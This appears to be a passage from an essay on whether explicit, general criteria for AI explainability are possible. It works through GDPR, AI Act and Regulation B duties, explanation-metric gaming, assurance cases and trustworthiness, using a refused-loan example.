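The first principle is nearly a rule, but only because it requires so little. NIST states that this principle alone does not require the evidence to be correct, informative or intelligible, so a program that printed the same sentence after every refusal might satisfy it. The other principles cover those qualities, but NIST set no pass mark for them. Under the knowledge-limits principle, a system should signal when a case is outside its competence, a requirement that most definitions of explanation omit. For example, if a bank trained its model on salaried employees, the model should flag an application from a self-employed person instead of scoring it and explaining the score.

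The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. A note adds that an explanation is meant to show why the system acted as it did, not to prove that it acted in the best way, so the standard separates explanation from justification. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes explainability methods for meeting the aims of different stakeholders. Developers can use it to choose a method, but regulators cannot use it to determine how much explanation is enough.

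| Text | Test | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | Standard, though a complex formula alone fails |
| AI Act, Article 13 | "Sufficiently transparent" for operators | Standard |
| AI Act, Article 13, instructions for use | Listed contents | Mostly a rule, with conditional items |
| AI Act, Article 86 | "Clear and meaningful explanations" | Standard |
| Regulation B | Specific, principal reasons | Standard, with a rule against citing only a low score |
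| EU expert group | A "suitable" explanation | Standard |
| NIST | Four principles | Standards, except that some explanation must exist |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Important factors, in a form humans can understand | Definition that needs judgement |

### The refused loan under two laws

Suppose that both the GDPR and Regulation B applied to the applicant with the score of 0.41. The bank has several possible replies:

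| Reply | GDPR after the 2025 ruling | Regulation B |
|---|---|---|
| "Your score was too low" | Fails | Fails |
| Every weight in an opaque model | Fails | Fails, because it does not identify the principal reasons |
| "Debt ratio" | Probably fails, because it omits the other data used | Passes |
| The feature attribution | Probably passes if the bank explains the numbers in plain words | Passes if it is accurate |
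| "A debt ratio of 0.38 would have been enough" | May pass, perhaps only with a list of the other data used | Probably passes |

The laws treat the least helpful replies the same way but differ on the two-word answer. That answer satisfies Regulation B, although it does not tell the applicant what ratio the bank would accept. Under the GDPR, a judge would still have to decide whether one counterfactual is enough or whether the bank must also show how a change in income would have affected the result.

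Regulation B also leaves the bank some choice over which reasons to give. The comments accept two methods for selecting them, as well as any other that produces substantially similar results. The bank can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just qualified, or with the average among all applicants. With invented averages, the comparison looks like this:

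| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just qualified | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Debt ratio | −0.13 | −0.03 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.13 |
| Time at address | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.02 |

Both methods put the debt ratio first. If the bank gives a second reason, it will be time at address under the first method and income under the second. Time at address raised this applicant's score, but by slightly less than it did for people who only just qualified. An applicant who reads "length of residence" would probably conclude that moving house had lowered their score.

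Neither duty to explain depends on how well the model forecasts defaults, so the bank could give a legally adequate explanation of a score even if the model did no better than chance. This makes sense if the purpose is to let people contest decisions, but it means that complying with either duty gives an applicant little reason to trust the model. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the supplier to give information about accuracy to the bank, but not to the applicant.

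### Assessing outcomes instead

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that a right to explanation can deliver what people want from it. "Meaningful information" is too broad to help, because the fact that an opaque algorithm made a decision is itself meaningful information and a sort of answer to why the decision happened. The 2025 ruling has since excluded that answer, but Taylor's main argument does not depend on it. It runs roughly as follows:

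1. People have a right to explanations only if the benefits are great enough to justify the burden of providing them.
2. The benefits are being able to judge whether decisions are fair, to pursue one's own goals, and to detect harm to society.
3. To provide these benefits, an explanation has to identify factors that made a difference to the decision, in a form that suits the purpose.
4. In many cases it also has to give reasons, which are difficult or impossible to obtain from automated systems.
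5. The case for a right is therefore in doubt, and it would be better to pursue the same benefits by assessing the outcomes of automated decisions.

Some problems are easier to find by comparing outcomes than by reading explanations. In 2020, British schools replaced final exams with calculated grades, and the calculation lowered the grades of students at schools with weak past results. Comparing results between schools can reveal this pattern, while an explanation of one student's grade might not.

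The argument is weaker when applied to factors that make a difference. Anyone who can run the bank's model can find out that a debt ratio of 0.38 would have changed the decision, even if the model is opaque. This serves the applicant's goals without attributing reasons to the model. If people want reasons, such as why time at address counts at all, they can ask the bank, which chose the inputs. The bank may not have a good answer, but the problem is then the bank's choices rather than the model's opacity.

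Checking only outcomes can also miss mistakes about individuals. Suppose the bank has the wrong debt figure for one applicant in 200. Correcting them could change the model's overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would probably miss the errors. An explanation that includes the wrong figure lets the applicant spot the mistake. An applicant with hundreds of entries on file needs to know which of them mattered. A right to check one's data, which Taylor could argue is enough, would not provide that information.

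### Explanations from an opponent

Bordt and colleagues raise a different problem, concerning the interests of whoever provides the explanation. They distinguish cooperative contexts from adversarial ones. In a cooperative context, a company that develops software to detect skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to understand it, so it has good reason to choose the most helpful explanation. In an adversarial context, a bank that has refused a loan may have to defend the refusal, so it has reason to choose an explanation that is difficult to challenge.

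Explanation methods often disagree, and each has adjustable settings, so a bank can run several and send the result it prefers without lying. Bordt and colleagues argue that this ambiguity is inherent in post hoc explanations of single decisions, and that outsiders usually cannot detect the manipulation. They conclude that such explanations cannot achieve the law's aims in adversarial contexts.

A true counterfactual explanation can still mislead. Suppose the bank's model also uses postcodes, and a different postcode would have raised the applicant's score to 0.50. The bank reports only that a debt ratio of 0.38 would have been enough. An auditor who enters 0.38 into the model will confirm this. But an applicant who suspects the bank of discriminating by neighbourhood needs to know about the postcode, and checking the bank's statement would not reveal its effect.

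The law already limits this kind of selection to some extent. Regulation B forbids lenders to omit a principal reason, so the bank would have to disclose the postcode if it was one. A regulator could also prescribe the method and the comparison group, so that the bank could not choose between "income" and "length of residence" after seeing which was easier to defend. Even then, some applicants might not learn what they want to know from the prescribed method, and the bank could design its model with that method in mind.

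A bank and a loan applicant sometimes want the same thing. The bank makes money by lending, so it may want the applicant to pay off some debt and apply again, and honest advice about the debt ratio would help both. Their interests conflict most when the true reason for a refusal would expose the bank to a complaint, which is also when the applicant most needs to know it.

Someone with access to the model could investigate on the applicant's behalf. The 2025 ruling allows a regulator or court to examine information that a company wants to keep secret, although the company does not have to hand over its model in every dispute. Bordt and colleagues would argue that an examiner with such access should test the decisions directly, because the explanation then adds little. They are right about discrimination, since the examiner can change the postcode and see whether the decision changes. Their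 argument is less convincing when an applicant wants to know what to do next, because the applicant still needs someone to report the result in words they can understand.

If a society does not want lenders to have any discretion of this kind, Bordt and colleagues see no solution except to forbid black boxes and require interpretable or otherwise constrained models. A lender that scores applicants with a short table of points could still choose which line to mention in a refusal letter, but the applicant could read the other lines if the lender also had to publish the table.

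## Why a general list of criteria is hard to write

Laws and technical standards mostly leave it to courts and inspectors to judge whether an explanation is adequate, and philosophers have not supplied a stricter test. Describing the literature on explainable AI, Capone and Bertolaso remarked that explicit, discrete and general criteria are not easy to provide. They traced the difficulty to two mistakes, but did not try to prove that such criteria are impossible.

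An everyday word such as "explanation" need not have a single technical definition. Capone and Bertolaso follow Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that an explanation removes or prevents a misunderstanding that would otherwise occur, but doesn't have to prevent every misunderstanding anyone can imagine. A shopper who wonders why a website recommends a product may need only a few facts about past purchases, while someone refused a loan needs much more data and sometimes technical knowledge. In both cases, the facts become an explanation when the person receiving them knows what to do with them.

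The other mistake is to assume that explaining an algorithm means looking inside it. People explain their own behaviour by justifying it afterwards, not by reporting the causes in their heads. Capone and Bertolaso think explanations of algorithms can work in much the same way.

They propose separate explanation procedures and criteria of justification for each sector, along with experts in each field who can justify a system's outputs after the fact. They give up on general criteria but still hope for explicit ones, although they do not draft any. They also want post hoc explanations to be able to convince people, but a false explanation can do this as well as a true one.

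Their point about everyday words does not rule out a general criterion. A tax law can define a "resident" as someone who spends at least 183 days a year in the country, whatever the word means in conversation, and a regulator could likewise set its own definition of "explainable". Showing that any such definition would fail requires a further argument, and there are at least five candidates.

### Different audiences and purposes

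An explanation is adequate only if it serves its recipient's purpose. Recipients differ in what they know and what they want, so an explanation that is adequate for one may be useless to another. A criterion that mentions only the algorithm will therefore be wrong for some recipients.

Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, give the example of a navigation system that directs a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because it has received an accident message. An engineer can find the reason in the system's message log, but the log is too long and technical for the average driver, who needs only a symbol on the map. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that whether an explanation method is suitable depends on what needs explaining, to whom and why, so asking which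 method is best overall is like asking which tool is best.

The natural reply is to include the audience and purpose in the criterion. Bohlender and Köhl call a system explainable to a group, with respect to some aspect of the system, if and only if someone or something can produce an explanation that makes any representative member of the group understand that aspect. The member must be representative, so one driver who cannot read maps does not make the whole system unexplainable. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four definitions of this kind and combines them into one that also mentions the context and goal of the explanation. It adds the requirements that the information be provably correct and contribute measurably to understanding. These definitions are not limited to cars or loans.

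However, they are not yet tests that an inspector could apply. Bohlender and Köhl acknowledge that their definition moves the vagueness from "explanation" to "understanding", which researchers would have to clarify for each group. Understanding is also hard to measure by its effects, since an engineer who receives the fix for a bug can repair the program without understanding what was wrong. The word "measurably" in Leue and colleagues' definition sets no minimum, so a letter would qualify if it raised the share of applicants who understood their refusal from 40 to 42 percent in a trial large enough to detect the change. A single bank might also need 60 tests, one for each combination of four audiences, five aspects of the model and three purposes.

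*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) sorts explanations by their source, depth and scope, and proposes that these three dimensions cover every possible explanation. They could help a bank describe what an applicant needs, but even a complete set of dimensions does not determine how much depth is enough. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) finds no detailed definition of an explainable autonomous system that developers could easily reuse, and advises them to work out the requirements with representative samples of all the system's stakeholders.

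Because audiences vary, a criterion cannot be based on the algorithm alone. A general template is still possible, but no one can use it to judge an explanation until it has been completed for a particular audience and purpose.

### Explainability by degrees

A decision tree with two end points is easy to follow, and a tree with a million is not. But it is hard to find the point in between where a tree stops being explainable:

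1. A tree with two end points is explainable enough for an applicant.
2. Adding one end point never makes an explainable tree unexplainable.
3. Therefore, a tree with a million end points is explainable enough for an applicant.

The conclusion is false, so anyone who wants a criterion has to reject the second premise and set a limit, but any limit looks arbitrary. If a regulator sets the limit at seven end points, a tree with seven passes and one with eight fails, although hardly any applicant would notice the difference.

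The law deals with this problem by setting thresholds. In many countries an 18-year-old may vote and someone a day younger may not, although political judgement develops gradually. Engineers also use thresholds. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes standards that rank systems by the assurance they need, from 1 to 4 in one scheme and from E to A in another. The exact position of a threshold can be arbitrary even if its rough position is not. Suppose 92 percent of applicants can trace their refusal through a decision tree with seven end points, 91 percent through one with eight and 35 percent through one with sixty. A limit of seven is no better than a limit of eight, but both are much better than a limit of sixty. Either would let a bank check in advance whether its model complies.

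Stipulation works best when people agree on what to measure. Age has a single scale, but the explainability of a decision tree depends on the number of end points, the length of each path and how familiar the inputs are. Someone has to decide whether a tree with nine end points and familiar inputs is more explainable than one with six end points and unfamiliar inputs.

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) face a similar problem with safety. They draw six aspects of a system, including performance, robustness and explainability, as the axes of a hexagonal chart, and treat the area inside the plotted line as a rough guide to safety. They acknowledge that only performance has an obvious measure. Even with perfect measurements, the area would depend on the order of the axes. A system with full marks on three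 aspects and zero on the other three would have an area of zero if the full marks and zeros alternated around the hexagon, but a third of the maximum if the three full marks were next to each other.

### Rules about how to apply rules

Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, uses the philosophy of language to argue that nobody will ever fully explain opaque algorithms. Demichelis takes one example from Willard Van Orman Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean the rabbit, its ears or an animal in that position, and the pointing does not settle which. Wittgenstein had argued that a rule for using a word needs an interpretation, which would be a further rule that needs its own interpretation, and so on without end.

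Demichelis concludes that there is no rule for applying a rule. People learn words from examples of their use. Developers train neural networks on examples too, so a network can learn to label snowy pictures "wolf". On this view, it is a mistake to look for the rule by which the network uses the word.

Demichelis writes about models, but the argument would apply equally to criteria for explanations. Suppose a regulator requires banks to explain refusals in plain words. The banks ask which words are plain, so the regulator publishes a list of the 3,000 most common ones. But many people do not know the financial senses of common words such as "interest" and "balance". The regulator then needs a rule about senses, and that rule will also contain words that need interpretation.

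The best reply is that this is true of nearly all words, and people still apply most of them reliably. No rule fully determines how people use "rabbit", but two people who count the rabbits in a field will usually get similar numbers. Wittgenstein himself thought that words get their meaning from how people use them. Regulators can establish a shared use by training inspectors on worked examples, and then measure whether the training worked. Suppose two inspectors each pass 80 of the same 100 letters. If they chose which letters to pass at random, they would agree on about 68. Agreement on 94 would suggest that the rule has a stable use, while agreement on 70 would suggest that it hardly has one.

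The argument does imply a limit on how explicit a criterion can be. A written criterion can replace an expert's intuition only among people who already apply its words in similar ways, and a new kind of system may have no past cases to learn from.

Demichelis's pessimism about models also depends on reserving the word "explainability" for a complete absence of ambiguity, as in mathematics. Few people who ask why a bank refused them want an explanation that strict. Demichelis accepts that partial interpretations are useful, and argues that a liberal society could not excuse a failure to attempt them when systems discriminate. Demichelis also warns that very theoretical discussions often serve to hide laziness or bad faith.

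### What happens when a criterion becomes a target

A criterion has to use something people can check as a substitute for what they really want, such as understanding. A developer who needs to pass has a reason to do so in the easiest way, which may improve the substitute without improving what people want. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) explains how this can happen even if a score is valid at first. Researchers validate the score on existing systems, but developers then build new systems to raise it, and for those systems a higher score may not mean a better explanation.

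Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that such a score can be easy to inflate. They studied explanations that highlight the words behind a model's classification of a text. One common score, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the model's confidence when someone deletes the highlighted words. For example, if a model is 70 percent confident that a film review is positive, and 40 percent confident without the highlighted words, the score is 0.3.

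The researchers trained a detector to recognise whether a text was a complete review or one with the highlighted words missing. Complete reviews went to the original model as usual. When words were missing, the program reported a confidence of zero in the original verdict, which raises the score in the example to 0.7, the maximum. The model's accuracy on complete reviews did not change, and neither did the explanations, but the average scores rose sharply:

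| How the method chooses words | Original score | Inflated score |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights inside the model | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the detector, randomly chosen words scored higher than any real explanation method did without it. Hsia and colleagues also studied a pair of measures designed to catch a different trick, in which the highlighting encodes the verdict. For instance, a program could highlight a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. Anyone who knew the code could read off the verdict, but the punctuation is not a reason for it. Simple codes like this got the best possible scores on these measures.

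Hsia and colleagues leave open the possibility of good measures. They point to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much published data can reveal about any one person, which researchers arrived at after years of other proposals. Regulators can also change how they test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. European regulators kept the emission limits but now test cars on the road as well as in the laboratory.

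A criterion is harder to cheat if it tests the purpose directly. A bank can satisfy a rule that its rejection letters use short sentences by writing "We look at many things." It would have more trouble with a rule that applicants must be able to say, after reading the letter, what change would have got them the loan. Even then, the bank could write letters that answer only that question. Goodhart's law is therefore a good reason to revise criteria regularly and keep some tests secret, but not to give up on criteria, since it also applies to school exams and tax rules, which are still in use.

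### One explanation from a good model and a bad one

The remaining argument concerns trust rather than explanation:

1. If a criterion identifies algorithms that are explainable enough to be trusted, an algorithm that meets it must be reliable enough to deserve trust.
2. Two algorithms can give a person the same explanation although one is much less reliable than the other.
3. Therefore, no criterion that considers only the explanation can be sufficient.

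Suppose two banks each use a model to assess 1,000 applications, half from salaried people and half from the self-employed. Both models use the same formula for salaried applicants and judge 450 of the 500 correctly. For the self-employed, the first model judges 450 correctly and the second only 150. The first model is right in 90 percent of all cases and the second in 60 percent, but a salaried applicant would get the same attribution and counterfactual from both.

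A second example avoids the objection that the models are equally reliable for this applicant because both are right about 90 percent of salaried people. A bank uses one model in two countries. Its forecasts for salaried applicants are right 90 percent of the time in the first country and 60 percent in the second, where people lose their jobs more often. Because the model is the same, every explanation of how it reached a score is the same in both countries, including the complete list of its weights.

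Many writers on explainable AI overlook this because they reason from a capability to a goal. They observe that a model lacks a capability such as interpretability, propose a method to supply it, and conclude that people will then trust the model. Critics object that this skips a step, because the bank has to use the explanation to justify its decision and the applicant has to accept the justification. An applicant may understand the explanation and still reject the justification, or may accept a bad one. The capability may also be unnecessary, since people can trust a system because of its past performance or its makers' reputation. In *Contextual Trust*, an undergraduate philosophy thesis, Kearns (2022) similarly complains that researchers in the field treat users' trust as extremely important but offer few criteria for recognising or even defining it.

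Explanations are sometimes evidence of reliability, which supports the case for criteria. Of the 57 features that Gor and colleagues measured in their trivia experiment, citing evidence from the question was among the best predictors that an AI's answer was right. But a developer could also train a worse model to cite evidence.

A better reply is to add a reliability condition. A regulator could require both an adequate explanation and forecasts that are right at least 85 percent of the time. This answers the argument but concedes the main point, because explanation is then only one part of the criterion of trustworthiness.

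### Contracts and criteria for one sector

One alternative to a general list is a set of contracts, each stating a specific behaviour that people trust a system to maintain. A bank could promise a certain accuracy and that at least 99 percent of its counterfactuals will prove correct when an inspector enters them into the model. Contracts can cover reliability and explanation separately, so nobody has to infer one from the other. But each contract covers only what its writers thought of, and one written for loans does not apply to bail.

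One advantage of criteria that cover a single sector, which Capone and Bertolaso prefer, is that many sectors already have procedures to build on. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes adding evidence from explanations to five checkpoints in the safety process for software in Britain's National Health Service. Before release, for example, developers would use explanations to look for hazards and record any they find in the hazard log that the process already requires. After release, they would monitor whether the explanations remain stable. Developers would therefore know what evidence to collect and when. Someone still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, but in a hospital that person can be a clinical safety specialist who has judged similar evidence before.

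### Arguing each case

Safety engineers often have to approve systems that no checklist fully covers. They use an assurance case, which *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) defines as a structured argument that a system meets its safety goals in its intended setting. A defeater is anything that weakens or invalidates a claim in the argument. A criterion based on this approach would be defeasible, meaning that a system that meets it passes unless someone finds a good enough reason to reject it.

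*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) presents a reusable argument of this kind. The argument's main claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. To support it, developers have to show that they chose a suitable and faithful explanation method, and that the right people receive the explanation at the right time and place, in a form they can understand.

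Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second uses the map to recommend a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians see the map with every diagnosis. Both networks remain opaque, but Ward and Habli argue that clinicians can follow the system's logic because they too identify the tissues before making a diagnosis.

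One defeater is that the second network might respond to some detail of the map that no clinician would consider relevant. The two stages would still resemble a clinician's procedure even though the reasons for the diagnosis were unlike a clinician's. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends working out what evidence would show a defeater to be true or false, and then collecting it. In the eye clinic, the team could alter supposedly irrelevant details of the map and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it does, they may have to modify the system or stop using it.

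This approach handles variety well because the pattern stays the same while the audience, method and evidence change. Its weakness is that the people writing the case usually want the system to pass. According to *Assurance 2.0*, confidence in a case should reflect the number and severity of the defeaters the team has considered and dealt with. But a team could list twenty feeble objections, refute them all and appear thorough. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about defeaters that merely inflate confidence, and about confidence figures that people can manipulate to look rigorous. It recommends that teams record why they dismissed each defeater and what they assumed in doing so, so that reviewers can check the reasoning and reopen the question if circumstances change.

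Jia and colleagues used explanation methods to produce evidence about a system that advises doctors on when to take patients off mechanical ventilation. They concluded that the methods were valuable for this purpose but could not on their own establish that the system was safe.

### Trustworthy to whom, and for what

Another way to avoid a universal list is to judge trustworthiness relative to the circumstances. Kearns describes lending a car to a friend who had learned to drive in a quiet suburb. The friend then drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco, and after that Kearns trusted the friend to drive alone in the suburb but not in the city. On this view, we should ask whether one party can trust another to do a particular thing in a particular context.

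In *Relativistic conceptions of trustworthiness*, Smart, Hall and Boniface (2022) report that most theories make trustworthiness relative in some way like this, which implies that people should assess a system only in the circumstances of its use. They also repeat the criticism that defining a trustworthy system by a list of features, such as security, privacy and robustness, does not explain why those features make it trustworthy, and so gives no guidance on what to add or remove when circumstances change.

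Smart and colleagues nevertheless defend a general account. On this account, a trustworthy party keeps the gap between people's expectations and its own behaviour as small as possible, either by doing what they expect or by correcting the expectation. They consider a man who would not trust his wife to fly a plane. She would refuse if he asked her to fly one, and her refusal would be a sign of trustworthiness, even though the case seems to show that she is trustworthy only in some matters. A loan model that flags self-employed applicants as outside its competence would also do well by this standard, as would a bank that publishes the model's error rates.

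The account applies to any system and needs no list of features, but it makes trustworthiness too easy to achieve. If a bank announced that its model was right only half the time, and it was, the model would count as trustworthy. Smart and colleagues accept a similar result for a military drone, which can count as trustworthy even to the enemy as long as it never leads them to expect mercy. Enemy soldiers who know what to expect can at least take cover, but a loan applicant who has nowhere else to borrow gains little from knowing how bad the model is.

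### A draft criterion for refused loans

A draft shows where the difficulties arise in practice. A bank's model for personal loans might count as explainable enough for refused applicants to trust if and only if it meets four conditions:

1. Each refusal letter states a change in debt, income or loan size that would have led to approval, and the model approves the application when an inspector enters that change.
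2. The letter names the factors that lowered the score, starting with the largest, until together they account for the shortfall. The regulator prescribes the attribution method.
3. At least 80 of 100 applicants who read their letters can say which of two changes would have got them the loan.
4. The model's forecasts were right for at least 85 percent of last year's borrowers, including a random sample whom the model would have refused.

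The applicant who scored 0.41 fell short by 0.09. The debt ratio lowered the score by 0.13, so the letter only has to name that factor. It could read: "Your debt payments take 45 percent of your income. At 38 percent, we would have approved the loan." This letter satisfies the first two conditions, and the bank can check the others with a survey and its repayment records.

In the larger model, which has 200 inputs, the three main factors account for only 0.04 of the shortfall and the others for about 0.0005 each, so the letter would have to name roughly 100 more. The bank could use a simpler model, or it could combine all 200 inputs into one factor called "financial profile" and name that. Combining them would satisfy the second condition but give the applicant no useful information. To prevent this, the regulator would have to add a rule about which inputs banks may combine.

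A model that does not deserve trust can also pass under the draft. If debt alone accounts for the shortfall, the applicant will not learn from the letter that the bank also marked them down for their postcode. A fifth condition could cover discrimination, but critics might then find another gap. The regulator could instead make the criterion defeasible, so that a model that meets the four conditions passes unless an auditor or applicant shows a serious fault that the conditions do not cover.

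The table compares this draft with three variations:

| Version | Explicit | Discrete | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four conditions | Yes, apart from a few words such as "factor" | Yes, with stipulated pass marks | No, only for refused personal loans |
| The same conditions with blanks for audience, purpose and pass marks | Only after someone fills in the blanks | Only after someone fills in the blanks | Yes, as a template |
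| The four conditions, unless someone shows a serious fault | Partly, because "serious" needs judgement | Yes, but the verdict is provisional | No |
| "People get the information they need to judge the decision" | Written down, but depends on judgement | No | Yes |

The draft is not general. It does not suit triage software, because a patient cannot change a scan to get a different result, and an auditor could not use it to find out whether the bank treats women and men alike. Each more general version replaces a number or a named factor with a word such as "enough" or "relevant", and the last version in the table is nearly as open to interpretation as the law's "meaningful information".

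The three properties are logically compatible. For example, the criterion "An algorithm is explainable enough to be trusted if and only if its explanations contain at most 100 words" is explicit, discrete and general, but a model that explained every refusal with the word "no" would satisfy it.
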